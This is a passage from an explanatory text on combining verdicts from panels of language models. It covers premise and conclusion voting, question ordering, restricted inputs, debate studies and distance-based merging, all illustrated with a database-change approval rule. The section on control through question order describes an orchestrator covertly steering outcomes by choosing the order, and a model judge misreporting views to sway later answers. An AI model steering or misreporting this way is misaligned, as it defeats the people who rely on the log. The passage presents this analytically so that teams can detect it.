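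*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes using numerical scores instead of yes/no votes to screen medical manuscripts. Three models score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the manuscript goes to human reviewers if the overall average is at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2. This rule is provisional until pilot data are available, so nobody yet knows whether the thresholds select the right manuscripts. Rejection without human involvement is opt-in for authors and requires a stricter two-out-of-three condition on the models' individual scores. This resembles the case for conclusion voting on risky actions, because one model's high score can't offset another's low score.

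*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) tests derived verdicts directly. Language models chose papers for literature reviews from titles and abstracts, using each review's criteria for including or excluding a paper. On a 5% sample of a benchmark with 34,528 entries, the researchers compared a model's overall verdict with one computed from its answers on the separate criteria. The computed verdicts did only slightly worse.

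This experiment used one model at a time, so it tests the derivation rule without the voting. If the models had applied the criteria consistently and the rule had expressed them correctly, the two verdicts would have matched. They probably differed in part because some criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract. A strict rule must still count such a criterion as met or unmet, whereas a model giving an overall verdict can ignore it. The loss was slight, however, and the models did poorly at the task in general. The eight newer models' decisions had an average correlation of 0.365 with the correct ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huotala and colleagues conclude that language models aren't yet ready to replace people in screening papers.

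Missing answers are also a central problem in matching patients to clinical trials. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system in which a language model breaks a trial's entry requirements into small conditions, writes down how they combine and looks up each one in the patient's record. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold, then derives whether the patient is eligible. VERDICT made more accurate decisions than the competing systems on two benchmarks of 552 and 363 patient-trial pairs.

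The solver correctly applies the rule it receives, but that rule can be wrong. The language model may mistranslate the trial's requirements, for example by writing "and" instead of "or", and the solver will then derive the wrong verdict from correct facts about the patient. The paper acknowledges this limit and keeps links to the original text so that a reader can find the mistake. Voting on the conditions wouldn't reveal it, because every model could answer every condition correctly.

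The patient's record may also lack a value that the rule needs, such as kidney function. VERDICT lets users set defaults for missing values. Without a default, the solver classifies the patient as eligible if any possible value would meet the trial's criteria. That makes sense when a doctor will examine the patient before treatment starts. A program that applies database changes should do the opposite and assume there is no rollback script if it is unknown whether one exists.

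A rule can also omit a relevant reason. Suppose a change was tested and can be undone, but would expose customer records while it runs. The policy doesn't mention exposure, so premise voting approves the change however many models notice the danger. A team can still ask each model about the conclusion, R, and use the answers only to flag changes for review. A model that accepts P and Q but rejects R has either misapplied the policy or found a problem the policy leaves out, and an engineer can find out which before the change goes live.

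## Deciding questions in a fixed order

Premise voting is a special case of the *sequential priority procedure*, which doesn't require anyone to sort the questions into premises and conclusions. The designer puts the questions in order, and the program processes them one at a time.

1. If the answers already on record settle the question, the program records the answer they imply.
2. If they leave it open, the panel votes, and the program records the majority answer.

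On the database checklist, premise voting is what happens when P and Q come before R.

The record is always consistent, because the program never adds an answer that the earlier ones rule out. With an odd number of models it is also complete, since each question gets its answer from one step or the other. The procedure therefore satisfies universal domain, anonymity and collective rationality. It violates systematicity, because votes on early questions can decide a later one. For panels that can tie, *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) restates a version by Peleg and Zamir in which the tie-break does not depend on which model cast which vote.

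The program has to check before each vote whether the record already settles the question. This takes almost no time on a short checklist and can save calls to the models. If R comes first and the panel accepts it, P and Q follow, so the panel doesn't have to vote on them.

### Three orders, three records

In the running example, majorities accept P and Q and reject R. The order of the questions determines which of these majorities the program overrules.

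| Order | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Matches the judgments of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P: yes, by vote | Q: yes, by vote | R: yes, implied | Model C |
| R, P, Q | R: no, by vote | P: yes, by vote | Q: no, implied | Model A |
| R, Q, P | R: no, by vote | Q: yes, by vote | P: no, implied | Model B |

The models' judgments are the same in every row. In each order, the recorded answer to the last question goes against the majority of the models. This is also true of the other three orders. For example, P, R, Q gives the same record as R, P, Q.

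If R isn't last, its recorded answer always matches the majority vote on R. Any majority that accepts R also accepts P and Q, so an earlier vote on one of them can't block it. A team can therefore make the more cautious decisions of conclusion voting and still answer every question. But the recorded reasons may depend only on the order. With the order R, P, Q, the recorded reason is that the change can't be undone, and with R, Q, P it is that nobody tested the change.

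### When the order makes no difference

List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002; journal article 2004) shows that the order can reverse the answer to some question exactly when the majority answers, taken one question at a time, are inconsistent with each other.

If the majority answers are consistent, every order gives the same record. The program never overrules a majority answer in this case, because no set of recorded answers can imply the opposite of another majority answer. If the majority answers are inconsistent, some of them imply one answer to a question while others imply the opposite, so the result can depend on the order. In the standing example, putting P and Q first produces "yes" on R, and putting R first produces "no".

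For three models and the database checklist, the order therefore matters on six of the 64 profiles. A program that has all the votes can detect these cases with a single consistency check on the majority answers. It does not need to try different orders, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten questions.

A program that skips the vote on settled questions can't make this check. With the order P, Q, R, no model votes on R, so the log doesn't show that two of the three models would have rejected the change. Collecting those votes anyway takes a little more computation, but it lets the team see when the order decided the outcome.

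List also describes a weaker kind of path-dependence, in which one order gives an answer and another leaves the question open. Suppose the panel accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of the models support it. Three of five models answer as C does, one as A does and one as B does, so P and Q have four supporters each and R has three. If the program decides P and Q first, it accepts both, and then accepts R because they imply it. If it takes R first, R falls short of the threshold and the program doesn't return to it. A last pass that records everything the accepted answers imply would remove this difference.

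Replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the outcome can depend on the order of the questions. By List's Theorem 5, this happens on some profile of judgments under any rule that treats the judges alike, uses the same formula for every question and always leads to a complete record.

A checklist is safe in any order exactly when no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, as Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013) state in *Unanimity Overruled*. This is also the test for majority voting. They also identify the records that at least one order can produce, which make up the *Condorcet set*. A permitted record belongs to this set if no other permitted record agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more.

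The policy permits four records in the running example. The records of A, B and C each match the majority on two questions. The fourth record, "no" to every question, matches the majority only in the rejection of R. A's record includes both that rejection and the majority's acceptance of P, so the fourth record is outside the Condorcet set and no order of questions produces it.

### Control through the order of questions

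An orchestrator often writes the list of questions the panel answers. If it can predict the votes, it can pick any record in the Condorcet set by choosing the order of the questions. This gives it much the same power as an orchestrator that openly rules on conflicts, but this power is hard to notice in the log because each entry is either a majority vote or a valid inference.

The effect can be drastic on longer lists of questions. In List's example, adapted from Pettit, three members of a government consider raising spending on education, health care and defence. They agree that the government can afford any two of these increases without raising taxes, but not all three. Each member supports a different pair of increases and opposes a tax rise.

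If taxes come up first, the government rules out a tax rise, approves more money for education and health care, and then has to refuse more for defence, although two members support it. If the three spending questions come up first, each passes by two votes to one, and the government is then committed to a tax rise that every member opposes.

Nehring and colleagues prove that some order can overrule a unanimous judgment on some profile exactly when the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set with four or more members. The database checklist has no such set. It takes at most two majority decisions to force an answer there, and any two majorities have a model in common. That model accepts both decisions and therefore what they imply, so the overruled view can't have been unanimous. In the budget example, three decisions together force the tax rise, and no member voted for all three.

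A program can prevent this by gathering every vote before it applies the order. It first records each answer on which all the models agree. Those answers can't conflict, since each consistent model gave all of them. The program then decides the remaining questions in the usual order.

For other conflicts, the team needs a reason for the order it chose. List notes that propositions can differ in status, as a constitutional principle differs from an ordinary law, and the order can reflect that difference. In the database example, the reasons for treating P and Q as the premises are also reasons for deciding R last. As with the list of premises, the team should fix the order before any votes come in. Even then, a judge may misreport its view on an early question to influence the result on a later one.

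The order of questions can also affect what a single model concludes if its answers are inconsistent. In another of List's examples, a person finds four claims plausible: that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom would make compulsory national service unjustifiable, that national service reduces crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. The person will reject national service if asked about freedom first and accept it if asked about crime first. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) explains framing effects, in which a person's choice depends on how the problem is presented, in the same way. An orchestrator that questions a language model step by step could accidentally produce such an effect.

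### When later models see earlier answers

List's theorems compare different orders while holding the votes fixed. In a pipeline, the models often read the record before voting, and this can change their votes.

Suppose the program tells all three models that the panel has found the change tested and reversible, then asks whether it may be applied. A and B each rejected one of those findings, but both can follow the policy and answer "yes". The log then shows a 3–0 vote for a change that two of the models would have refused on their own. Neither model has reasoned badly, because the program asked what follows from the record, but a reader of the log may take the answers for the models' own views of the change. To get those views, the team has to ask the models without showing them the record, or ask both questions and store the answers separately.

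Models that see one another's votes on the *same* question can lose accuracy as well. Suppose 101 models, each 80% accurate and with independent errors, vote in turn, and each follows the leading answer once it is two votes ahead. The first answer to gain that lead then wins. The correct answer gets there first with probability

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94,

so the panel is wrong about 6% of the time, whereas with secret votes it would almost never be wrong. The log would usually show a huge majority either way.

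People do something similar in meetings. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) discusses committee and jury members who publicly go along with what seems to be the group's view while privately disagreeing, and proposes an oral voting procedure to counter this. The remedy is easier in software, because a program can question all the models at once and hide their answers until all have answered.

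Secret votes don't stop an early mistake from spreading to later questions. If P comes first and the panel wrongly finds that nobody tested the change, that answer settles R, and the panel never votes on whether to apply the change. In a longer pipeline, many decisions may depend on the same mistake.

### Revising an earlier decision

List calls the procedure described so far *priority to the past*, because earlier answers override later votes. Under the opposite rule he mentions, *priority to the present*, the group accepts the new answer and changes earlier ones to fit. The political party in List and Pettit's example faces this choice in September, when its January and June votes constrain its decision.

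Suppose the panel has recorded P and Q and then votes two to one against R. The program could respond in several ways.

| Response to the conflict | Result in the standing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the record and override the new vote | C's judgments | Early mistakes stay in place |
| Keep the new vote and withdraw the earlier answer with the smaller majority | A tie, since P and Q each won by two to one | Work that relied on the withdrawn answer needs checking |
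| Let newer answers override older ones | B's judgments, since P is the oldest answer | The same, and old answers are never secure |
| Reopen all three questions | Depends on the new votes | More calls to the models, perhaps without end |

Letting newer answers override older ones gives the same result as running the original procedure in reverse order, so the result is still path-dependent. This is why the table shows B's judgments, which are the result for the order R, Q, P.

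Reopening questions can also trap the program in a loop. Suppose the models' votes never change, and after each conflict the program withdraws the oldest of the three answers and asks that question again. When the models vote against R, the program withdraws its answer on P. They vote for P again, so it withdraws its answer on Q. They vote for Q again, so it withdraws its answer on R. They vote against R again, so it withdraws its answer on P, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, a program needs a limit on the number of revisions, or a rule that it reopens a question only when there is new evidence.

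The evidence rule is better, because a conflict alone rarely shows that an earlier answer was wrong. Suppose database changes meet each requirement half the time, independently, and the three models are each 80% accurate with independent errors. When their votes split as in the standing example, there is a 64% chance that both findings are right, a 16% chance that only the finding on P is wrong, and a 16% chance that only the finding on Q is wrong. The vote against R doesn't change these figures, because each model worked out its answer on R from its judgments of P and Q.

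Keeping the record is therefore the best guess, but the 36% chance that the change fails a requirement is high compared with about 17% when majorities accept all three propositions. A conflict is a good reason to have an engineer or a fresh model inspect the change before the system applies it. If the inspection finds that the test log belongs to a different change, that is grounds for the program to withdraw P.

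To withdraw an answer safely, the program must be able to find what depends on it. It should store whether each answer came from a vote or an inference and, for an inference, which earlier answers it was based on. If the program withdraws Q, it can then find and recheck R, along with any work that a planning agent scheduled on the assumption that the change was reversible.

Some actions can't be undone, however. List gives the burden of reversing a decision as one reason for giving earlier decisions priority, along with precedent and the loss of credibility when a group breaks its commitments. Once the system has irreversibly changed data, correcting the record won't restore the data. The system should check for conflicts just before such an action, while revision is still easy.

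### A million decisions in a row

An experiment from November 2025 shows that a long sequence of binding decisions can succeed without any revision. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

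Each move used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. The prompt contained the rules, a complete strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the new position, and the program passed both to the next call.

The program sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins a race to a lead of *k* with probability

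*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If each answer had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a system that took the first answer each time would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million moves. If it required a lead of two votes, it would complete the puzzle about 35% of the time, and with a lead of three, 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

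The system made no errors. Three votes settled the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. An error rate of one in a thousand would leave about 3,100 moves undecided after three votes. A few moves took more than five rounds, and one took 18.

In the sample answers for that move, the model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top when disk 2 was. As a result, it placed the moved disk at one end of the list in some answers and at the other end in others. The program counted only exact matches, so it treated these as two separate candidates.

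Voting worked because repeated calls seldom made the same mistake on the same move. In two test runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both. Each call was also given only what it needed for one move, so earlier reasoning couldn't confuse it. Errors were much more common in answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

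The result is impressive evidence for voting at every step, and it contrasts with the poor planning results of the multi-agent systems that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested. But we can learn little from it about panels that disagree on matters of judgment. Every position in the puzzle has one correct next move under the strategy, and the researchers knew what it was, so they could measure the model's error rate in advance and choose the lead accordingly. A team that asks whether a database change can be undone usually has no known correct answers to measure errors against.

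More votes help only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a model answers a contested question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten cuts this to 2%, because further samples from the same model tend to widen the wrong answer's lead.

The puzzle also can't produce the conflict in the standing example. Each position determines the next question, so the order is fixed, and the model never judges the final position separately from the moves that lead to it. By contrast, a panel reviewing a database change can have evidence about all three questions at once, so its majorities can contradict one another even if the program counts every vote correctly.

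Meyerson and colleagues similarly distinguish executing a known plan from finding one. They expect finding a plan to involve uncertainty that voting can't always remove. In a preliminary test, they let models divide a problem into parts themselves and vote on both the division and the answers. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and pairs of six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This extends the method to tasks without a ready-made plan, but multiplication still has a single correct answer that a program can check.

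## Restricting what the models may report

A team can keep majority voting on every question if it gives up universal domain and admits only profiles on which the majority judgments are consistent. With three models and the database checklist, it needs to exclude six of the 64 profiles. For larger panels and other checklists, it needs a general way to recognise the profiles it can admit and to make the models produce them.

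### Lining up the judges

A profile is *unidimensionally aligned* if we can arrange the judges in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is to one side of everyone who rejects it. The supporters may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another, and any order works for a proposition on which the judges are unanimous. The five models below are listed in a suitable order.

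| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: tested | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Q: can be undone | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| R: may be applied | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The majority's answers match those of model 3, the middle model. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proves that this always happens when the number of judges is odd. Let *m* be the middle judge, with (*n* − 1)/2 judges on each side.

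1. Suppose *m* accepts a proposition. Its opponents then all stand to the left of *m* or all stand to the right, so everyone on the other side accepts it too. Counting *m*, it has at least (*n* + 1)/2 supporters, which is a majority.
2. Suppose *m* rejects a proposition. By the same argument, at least (*n* + 1)/2 judges reject it.
3. The majority therefore accepts exactly what *m* accepts. Since *m*'s judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed, so is the panel's.

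On aligned profiles, majority voting thus satisfies anonymity, systematicity and collective rationality, and List shows that no other rule does. With an even number of judges, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept. Only tied questions then stay open, and the program can settle them by always adopting the answer of the same middle judge.

Models A, B and C in the running example can't be ordered so that, on every question, the models answering yes are all on one side and those answering no are all on the other. A is alone in its answer on Q, B on P and C on R, so whichever model is placed in the middle disagrees with both of its neighbors on one question.

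On the database checklist, a profile fails to align exactly when all three of those judgment sets appear in it. With three models, requiring alignment rules out only the six profiles that produce a contradiction. With more models, it also rules out some profiles whose majority judgments are consistent. If three of five models answer as C does, one as A does and one as B does, majorities accept P, Q and R without contradiction, although the models can't be ordered in a line as alignment requires. List acknowledges that alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

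*Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List 2010) gives looser conditions. Some let the line differ from one group of questions to another, since a person can be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Others need no line at all. For example, if no model accepts both P and Q, majorities can't accept both either, because any two majorities share a model. Dietrich and List also prove that, on a large class of domains, majority voting is the only consistent rule that treats judges alike and treats acceptance and rejection alike, so a team that restricts its inputs to one of these domains and wants a consistent rule with both properties has to use majority voting.

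### Estimates that rise together

In their 2026 article, Dietrich and List describe a similar restriction for numerical estimates. A profile is *comonotonic* if, for any two judges, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The judges can then be ranked in the same order on every variable, so the middle judge's estimates are the medians. The medians are consistent because that judge's estimates are consistent.

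The forecasters in the GDP example don't meet this condition, since forecaster 2 expects the lowest output per worker but the most workers. Suppose we redistribute the same estimates among the forecasters so that whoever expects higher output per worker also expects more workers.

| | Output per worker (€ thousand) | Workers (million) | GDP (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 87 | 25 | 2,175 |
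| Moderate | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Optimist | 116 | 39 | 4,524 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,152 |

The first two medians now multiply to the third. The averages are still inconsistent, since 103 × 30 gives 3,090.

The median stays consistent even if some variables fall steadily along the line while others rise, because the middle judge still gives the middle value of each. Other quantiles don't generally stay consistent. A team that wanted cautious figures might take the lowest estimate of each variable, but if one variable falls along the line while another rises, those estimates come from judges at opposite ends and may be inconsistent with each other.

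### One score and three thresholds

List suggests that alignment could arise among people if they take positions on a single scale, such as from most liberal to most conservative, and each proposition has a threshold on that scale separating its supporters from its opponents. A program can impose this arrangement on models. Each model reports one safety score from 0 to 100, and the program converts that score into verdicts using thresholds the team fixed in advance: 40 for P, 60 for Q and 60 for R.

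| Score | P: tested | Q: can be undone | R: may be applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 39 | no | no | no |
| 40 to 59 | yes | no | no |
| 60 to 100 | yes | yes | yes |

Every row satisfies the policy. R's threshold has to equal the higher of the other two, because R holds exactly when P and Q both do. If the team raised R's threshold to 80, a score of 70 would mean "tested, can be undone, may not be applied", and a single model could violate the policy.

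The models can be ordered by score, so the median score determines all three verdicts. With scores of 45, 55 and 90, the median is 55, so the panel records that the change was tested, can't be undone and may not be applied. No combination of scores produces a contradiction, even if the models judge badly.

The drawback is that no model can report "can be undone but untested". Model B holds this view in the standing example, so any score it gives will misstate that view.

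| B's score | Where the score misstates B's view | Median | Panel's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Q | 50 | Don't apply |
| 50 | P and Q | 50 | Don't apply |
| 70 | P and R | 70 | Apply |

The decision depends on how B combines its views on two things into one score. The prompt can settle this by telling the models to score every untested change below 40. A model then gives a score of 60 or more only if it accepts both premises, so the panel applies exactly the changes that it would under conclusion voting. The recorded answer on Q adds no information, since it always matches the answer on R.

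Adding models doesn't recover the information lost by restricting their reports. Suppose the two requirements are that a change has been tested and that it can be undone. If half of all changes meet each requirement, independently, a quarter can be undone but are untested. The panel's record is wrong about all of these, even if every model judges both requirements correctly. Under the cautious prompt, an engineer reads that such a change can't be undone and looks for a fault in a working rollback script.

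A single score works much better for questions that measure one thing, such as the earlier checklist about how many stages of testing a change had passed. Each consistent set of answers to that checklist corresponds to a range of scores. Testing and reversibility are separate properties, so using a single score for both keeps the answers consistent by making one common situation impossible to describe.

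### Discussion until the views align

List and Pettit proposed that a human group might avoid the contradiction through discussion. If discussion leads a majority to share the same answers on every question, those answers become the group's record, and they are consistent. But List and Pettit also cited a reason for doubt, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on how discussion can drive groups to extremes.

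Agreement on answers is different from alignment along one dimension. Models with safety scores of 10, 50 and 90 give three different sets of answers, but they are perfectly aligned. Conversely, discussion that changes a few answers can create a contradiction. Suppose that in a panel of five, one model answers as A does, one as B does, one as C does, and two reject everything. Majorities consistently reject all three propositions. After discussion, one of the two models that rejected everything accepts that the change was tested (P), and the other accepts that it can be undone (Q). Three models then accept P, three accept Q and only one accepts R, so the majority judgments are inconsistent.

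Experiments on debate among language models have mostly measured agreement on one question at a time, so they provide evidence about convergence but not directly about alignment. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers whether each of 600 programs was correct. The models first answered separately, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and extracts from their reasoning. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow throughout, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. The majority was initially wrong on 24 programs, and the models disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously.

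The models' arguments explain little of this convergence. Asking each model to reconsider without seeing any other model's view produced 79.6% of the first-round rise in unanimity. Showing each model the others' verdicts without their reasoning produced 91.5%. When models changed their verdicts during the first round of debate, they moved towards the majority of their peers 96.3% of the time.

The 291 programs were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program on which a model gave an unreadable answer, and the dropped programs were more often contested. The panel also consisted largely of small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini. But unanimity rose in much the same way in a smaller test on mathematics problems.

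Panels of identical models seem to gain least from discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of a small model on hard mathematics and knowledge questions. In some settings, the copies adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each copy correct its own work alone, and was no more accurate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, cite a theoretical reason: if the models are identical and all revise their beliefs in the same way, debate leaves their expected accuracy unchanged.

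*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) directly compared identical and varied panels. The judges read a debate about a scientific or technological topic, gave verdicts and then discussed them for three rounds. The researchers had given about half the judges a true background belief about the topic and the rest a false one, which kept accuracy fairly close to 50%.

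| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, forced to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The change in the first row wasn't statistically significant, but the changes in the other two were. In panels of seven copies, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In varied panels of seven, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This is good evidence that variety makes discussion more useful, though the varied judges also had different personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

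Discussion doesn't always end in agreement, especially on questions without a clear right answer. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday moral disputes posted on Reddit. Depending on the pair, 9.4% to 17.4% of the disputes remained unresolved after four rounds. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 0.6% of the disputes and Gemini in 41.2%. The two agreed at once on 53.6% of the disputes. When they agreed only later, it was nearly always because Gemini had changed its verdict.

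Discussion can also move numerical views apart. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) reports that discussion narrowed the spread of models' importance scores from 0.061 to 0.035 in one condition, but roughly doubled it in another, from 0.022 to more than 0.04. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that discussion moves the opinions of some model families outside their initial range, which resembles Sunstein's worry about people. In a panel that reports safety scores, this could raise the median above 60 and lead the panel to approve a database change that every model had initially scored below 60.

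### Admitting only similar models

A team could instead choose models that tend to agree. Their agreement may reflect the choice of model more than the question. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, gave seven evaluators values to apply, such as security or simplicity, and had each rank three policy options after reading a debate. Across 120 deliberations, Sela compared panels of seven different small models with panels in which one small model played every role.

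First choices clustered on one option more strongly in the single-model panels than in the mixed panels. The clustering scores were 70.9% and 46.1% respectively on a child welfare question, and 46.0% and 22.9% on a housing question. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model housing runs. In the 35 mixed runs, rent control won 15 and public housing won 12. The single model apparently favoured public housing whatever values Sela told it to apply.

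Sela argues that agreement is a failure on such questions, because the purpose is to show where different values lead. An earlier version of the system let evaluators reconsider after reading summaries of one another's criticisms, which made the artificial agreement worse. The small models either kept their positions or gave them up completely, often for an option that none of them had originally chosen.

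Using similar models can also reduce accuracy on questions that have a right answer. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), teams that combined o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet consistently beat single-vendor teams on two sets of medical cases, because they found correct diagnoses that the single-vendor teams missed.

Using similar models does not guarantee consistency either. If copies of one model err independently, their majority judgments contradict one another as often as those of different models with the same accuracy.

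A more careful selection would admit models that differ only in strictness, such as one model run with a lenient, a standard and a strict prompt, so that each version accepts everything that a stricter one accepts. These profiles are always aligned, with the standard version in the middle. But the majority judgment then always matches the standard version's, which makes that version a dictator, and the team could drop the other two. Voting on aligned profiles is useful only if different models take the middle place on different changes.

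### When the answers don't fit

A rule for restricted inputs has no output for a profile outside its domain, so the team must decide in advance how the program handles such a profile. The score design avoids the problem as long as every model returns a valid score. If models answer P, Q and R freely, some profiles will fall outside the domain. The program can check the majority answers against the policy instead of testing for alignment. This check accepts every aligned profile from an odd-sized panel, and also any unaligned profile whose majority answers comply with the policy.

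Having the models discuss a conflict until the check passes is a poor way to handle it. Shu's results suggest that the models would become nearly unanimous but hardly more accurate, and the disagreement that revealed the problem would be gone. Shu advises verifying answers before the models see one another's or reconsider their own. The program should therefore save the original answers and pass the whole conflict to whoever decides next.

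Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) offer some support for passing conflicts on. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, they tested shared memories for debating agents, comparing those that handed over a ranked set of contradictory facts with those that handed over only the top-ranked fact. Handing over the full set raised F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.340. Of 122 planted false items, the number that misled the system fell from 22 to 7. However, these conflicts were between stored facts, and a panel's verdicts may behave differently.

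The program can hold a database change and refer it to an engineer. The table compares this procedure with the two earlier ones, assuming three models that are each 80% accurate and err independently.

| | Premise voting | Conclusion voting | Majority voting with referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes refused | 19.7% | 29.5% | 19.7% |
| Sound changes referred | none | none | 9.8% |
| Changes with one fault approved | 9.3% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
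| Changes with one fault referred | none | none | 2.5% |

On each kind of error, referral does as well as the better of premise voting and conclusion voting, because the engineer receives exactly the cases on which the two procedures disagree. If each requirement is independently met half the time, these cases make up 3.8% of all changes. When no engineer is available, the program has to use one of the two procedures instead.

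## Choosing the consistent set closest to the votes

When the majority verdicts are inconsistent, a program can use *distance-based merging*, which chooses the consistent set of verdicts closest to the models' answers. This method works on every profile and doesn't favour one model or depend on the order of the questions. It violates independence, and therefore systematicity, because the votes on P and Q can affect the verdict on R.

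According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientists Konieczny and Pino Pérez developed the standard theory of merging under fixed constraints from 1998 on. Pigozzi applied it to judgment aggregation in *Belief Merging and the Discursive Dilemma* (2006), and Miller and Osherson compared four distance-based methods in *Methods for Distance Based Judgment Aggregation* (2009). The most common method, often called the Kemeny rule or the median rule, has three steps.

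1. List every complete set of answers that the policy permits.
2. Count the questions on which each of these sets differs from each model's set. This count is the *Hamming distance*.
3. Add up the distances for each permitted set and choose the set with the smallest total.

In the standing example, the policy permits four sets.

| Permitted record (P, Q, R) | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
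|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes (C's) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| yes, no, no (A's) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no (B's) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority's answers, "yes, yes, no", differ from the models' votes in only 3 places in total, but the policy forbids that combination. The rule excludes "no" to all three questions and leaves a three-way tie between the sets of answers the models gave.

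### Why small panels tie

A record's total distance is the number of individual votes it overrules. The majority answers always overrule the fewest, so the rule returns them whenever they are consistent. Otherwise it restores consistency by reversing the majority answers with the smallest combined margin. In the standing example, each majority won by one vote, and reversing any one answer removes the contradiction.

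With three models and the database checklist, the rule therefore returns the ordinary majority record on 58 profiles and ties on the other six, so a tie-break decides every conflict. If ties go to refusal, the system makes the same decisions as conclusion voting. If they go to approval, it makes the same decisions as premise voting. To report a complete record, a program that refuses must also choose between A's reason and B's.

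Larger panels can produce a clear winner. Pigozzi and Hartmann, in *Merging judgments and the problem of truth-tracking*, give a case with seven judges. Three answer as C does, two as A does and two as B does. P and Q each win by five votes to two, but R loses by four to three. C's record has a total distance of 8, compared with 10 for A's and B's and 13 for "no" to everything, so the rule approves. With an odd number of judges, the rule needs at least seven to overrule a majority against R without a tie-break.

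This case also shows the loss of independence. Suppose the four judges who reject R also reject P and Q. R still has three supporters out of seven, but majorities now reject all three propositions. Those judgments are consistent, so the rule adopts them and rejects R.

### Several meanings of "closest"

Changing how the program measures distance can change the decision. The table applies five measures to the standing example.

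| What the program minimises | C's record | A's or B's record | "No" to everything | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of differing answers | 4 | 4 | 5 | Tie |
| Differing answers for the model that disagrees most | 2 | 2 | 3 | Tie |
| Differences from the majority answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | Tie |
| Changes to the models' sets that would make this the majority record | 2 | 1 | 2 | Refuse |
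| Steps between neighbouring permitted records | 2 | 3 | 4 | Approve |

The fourth measure requires each model's set of answers to remain consistent. If A changed its answer on P to "no", the majority answers would match B's record. For them to match C's record, A or B would have to change two answers, because accepting R also means accepting the premise it had rejected.

The last measure comes from Duddy and Piggins, who object that Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. A and C differ on Q, and that difference alone makes them differ on R. Their measure instead counts the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one record into another, so A and C are one step apart and A and B are two. On the database checklist, this measure counts only disagreements about P and Q, so it gives the same result as premise voting.

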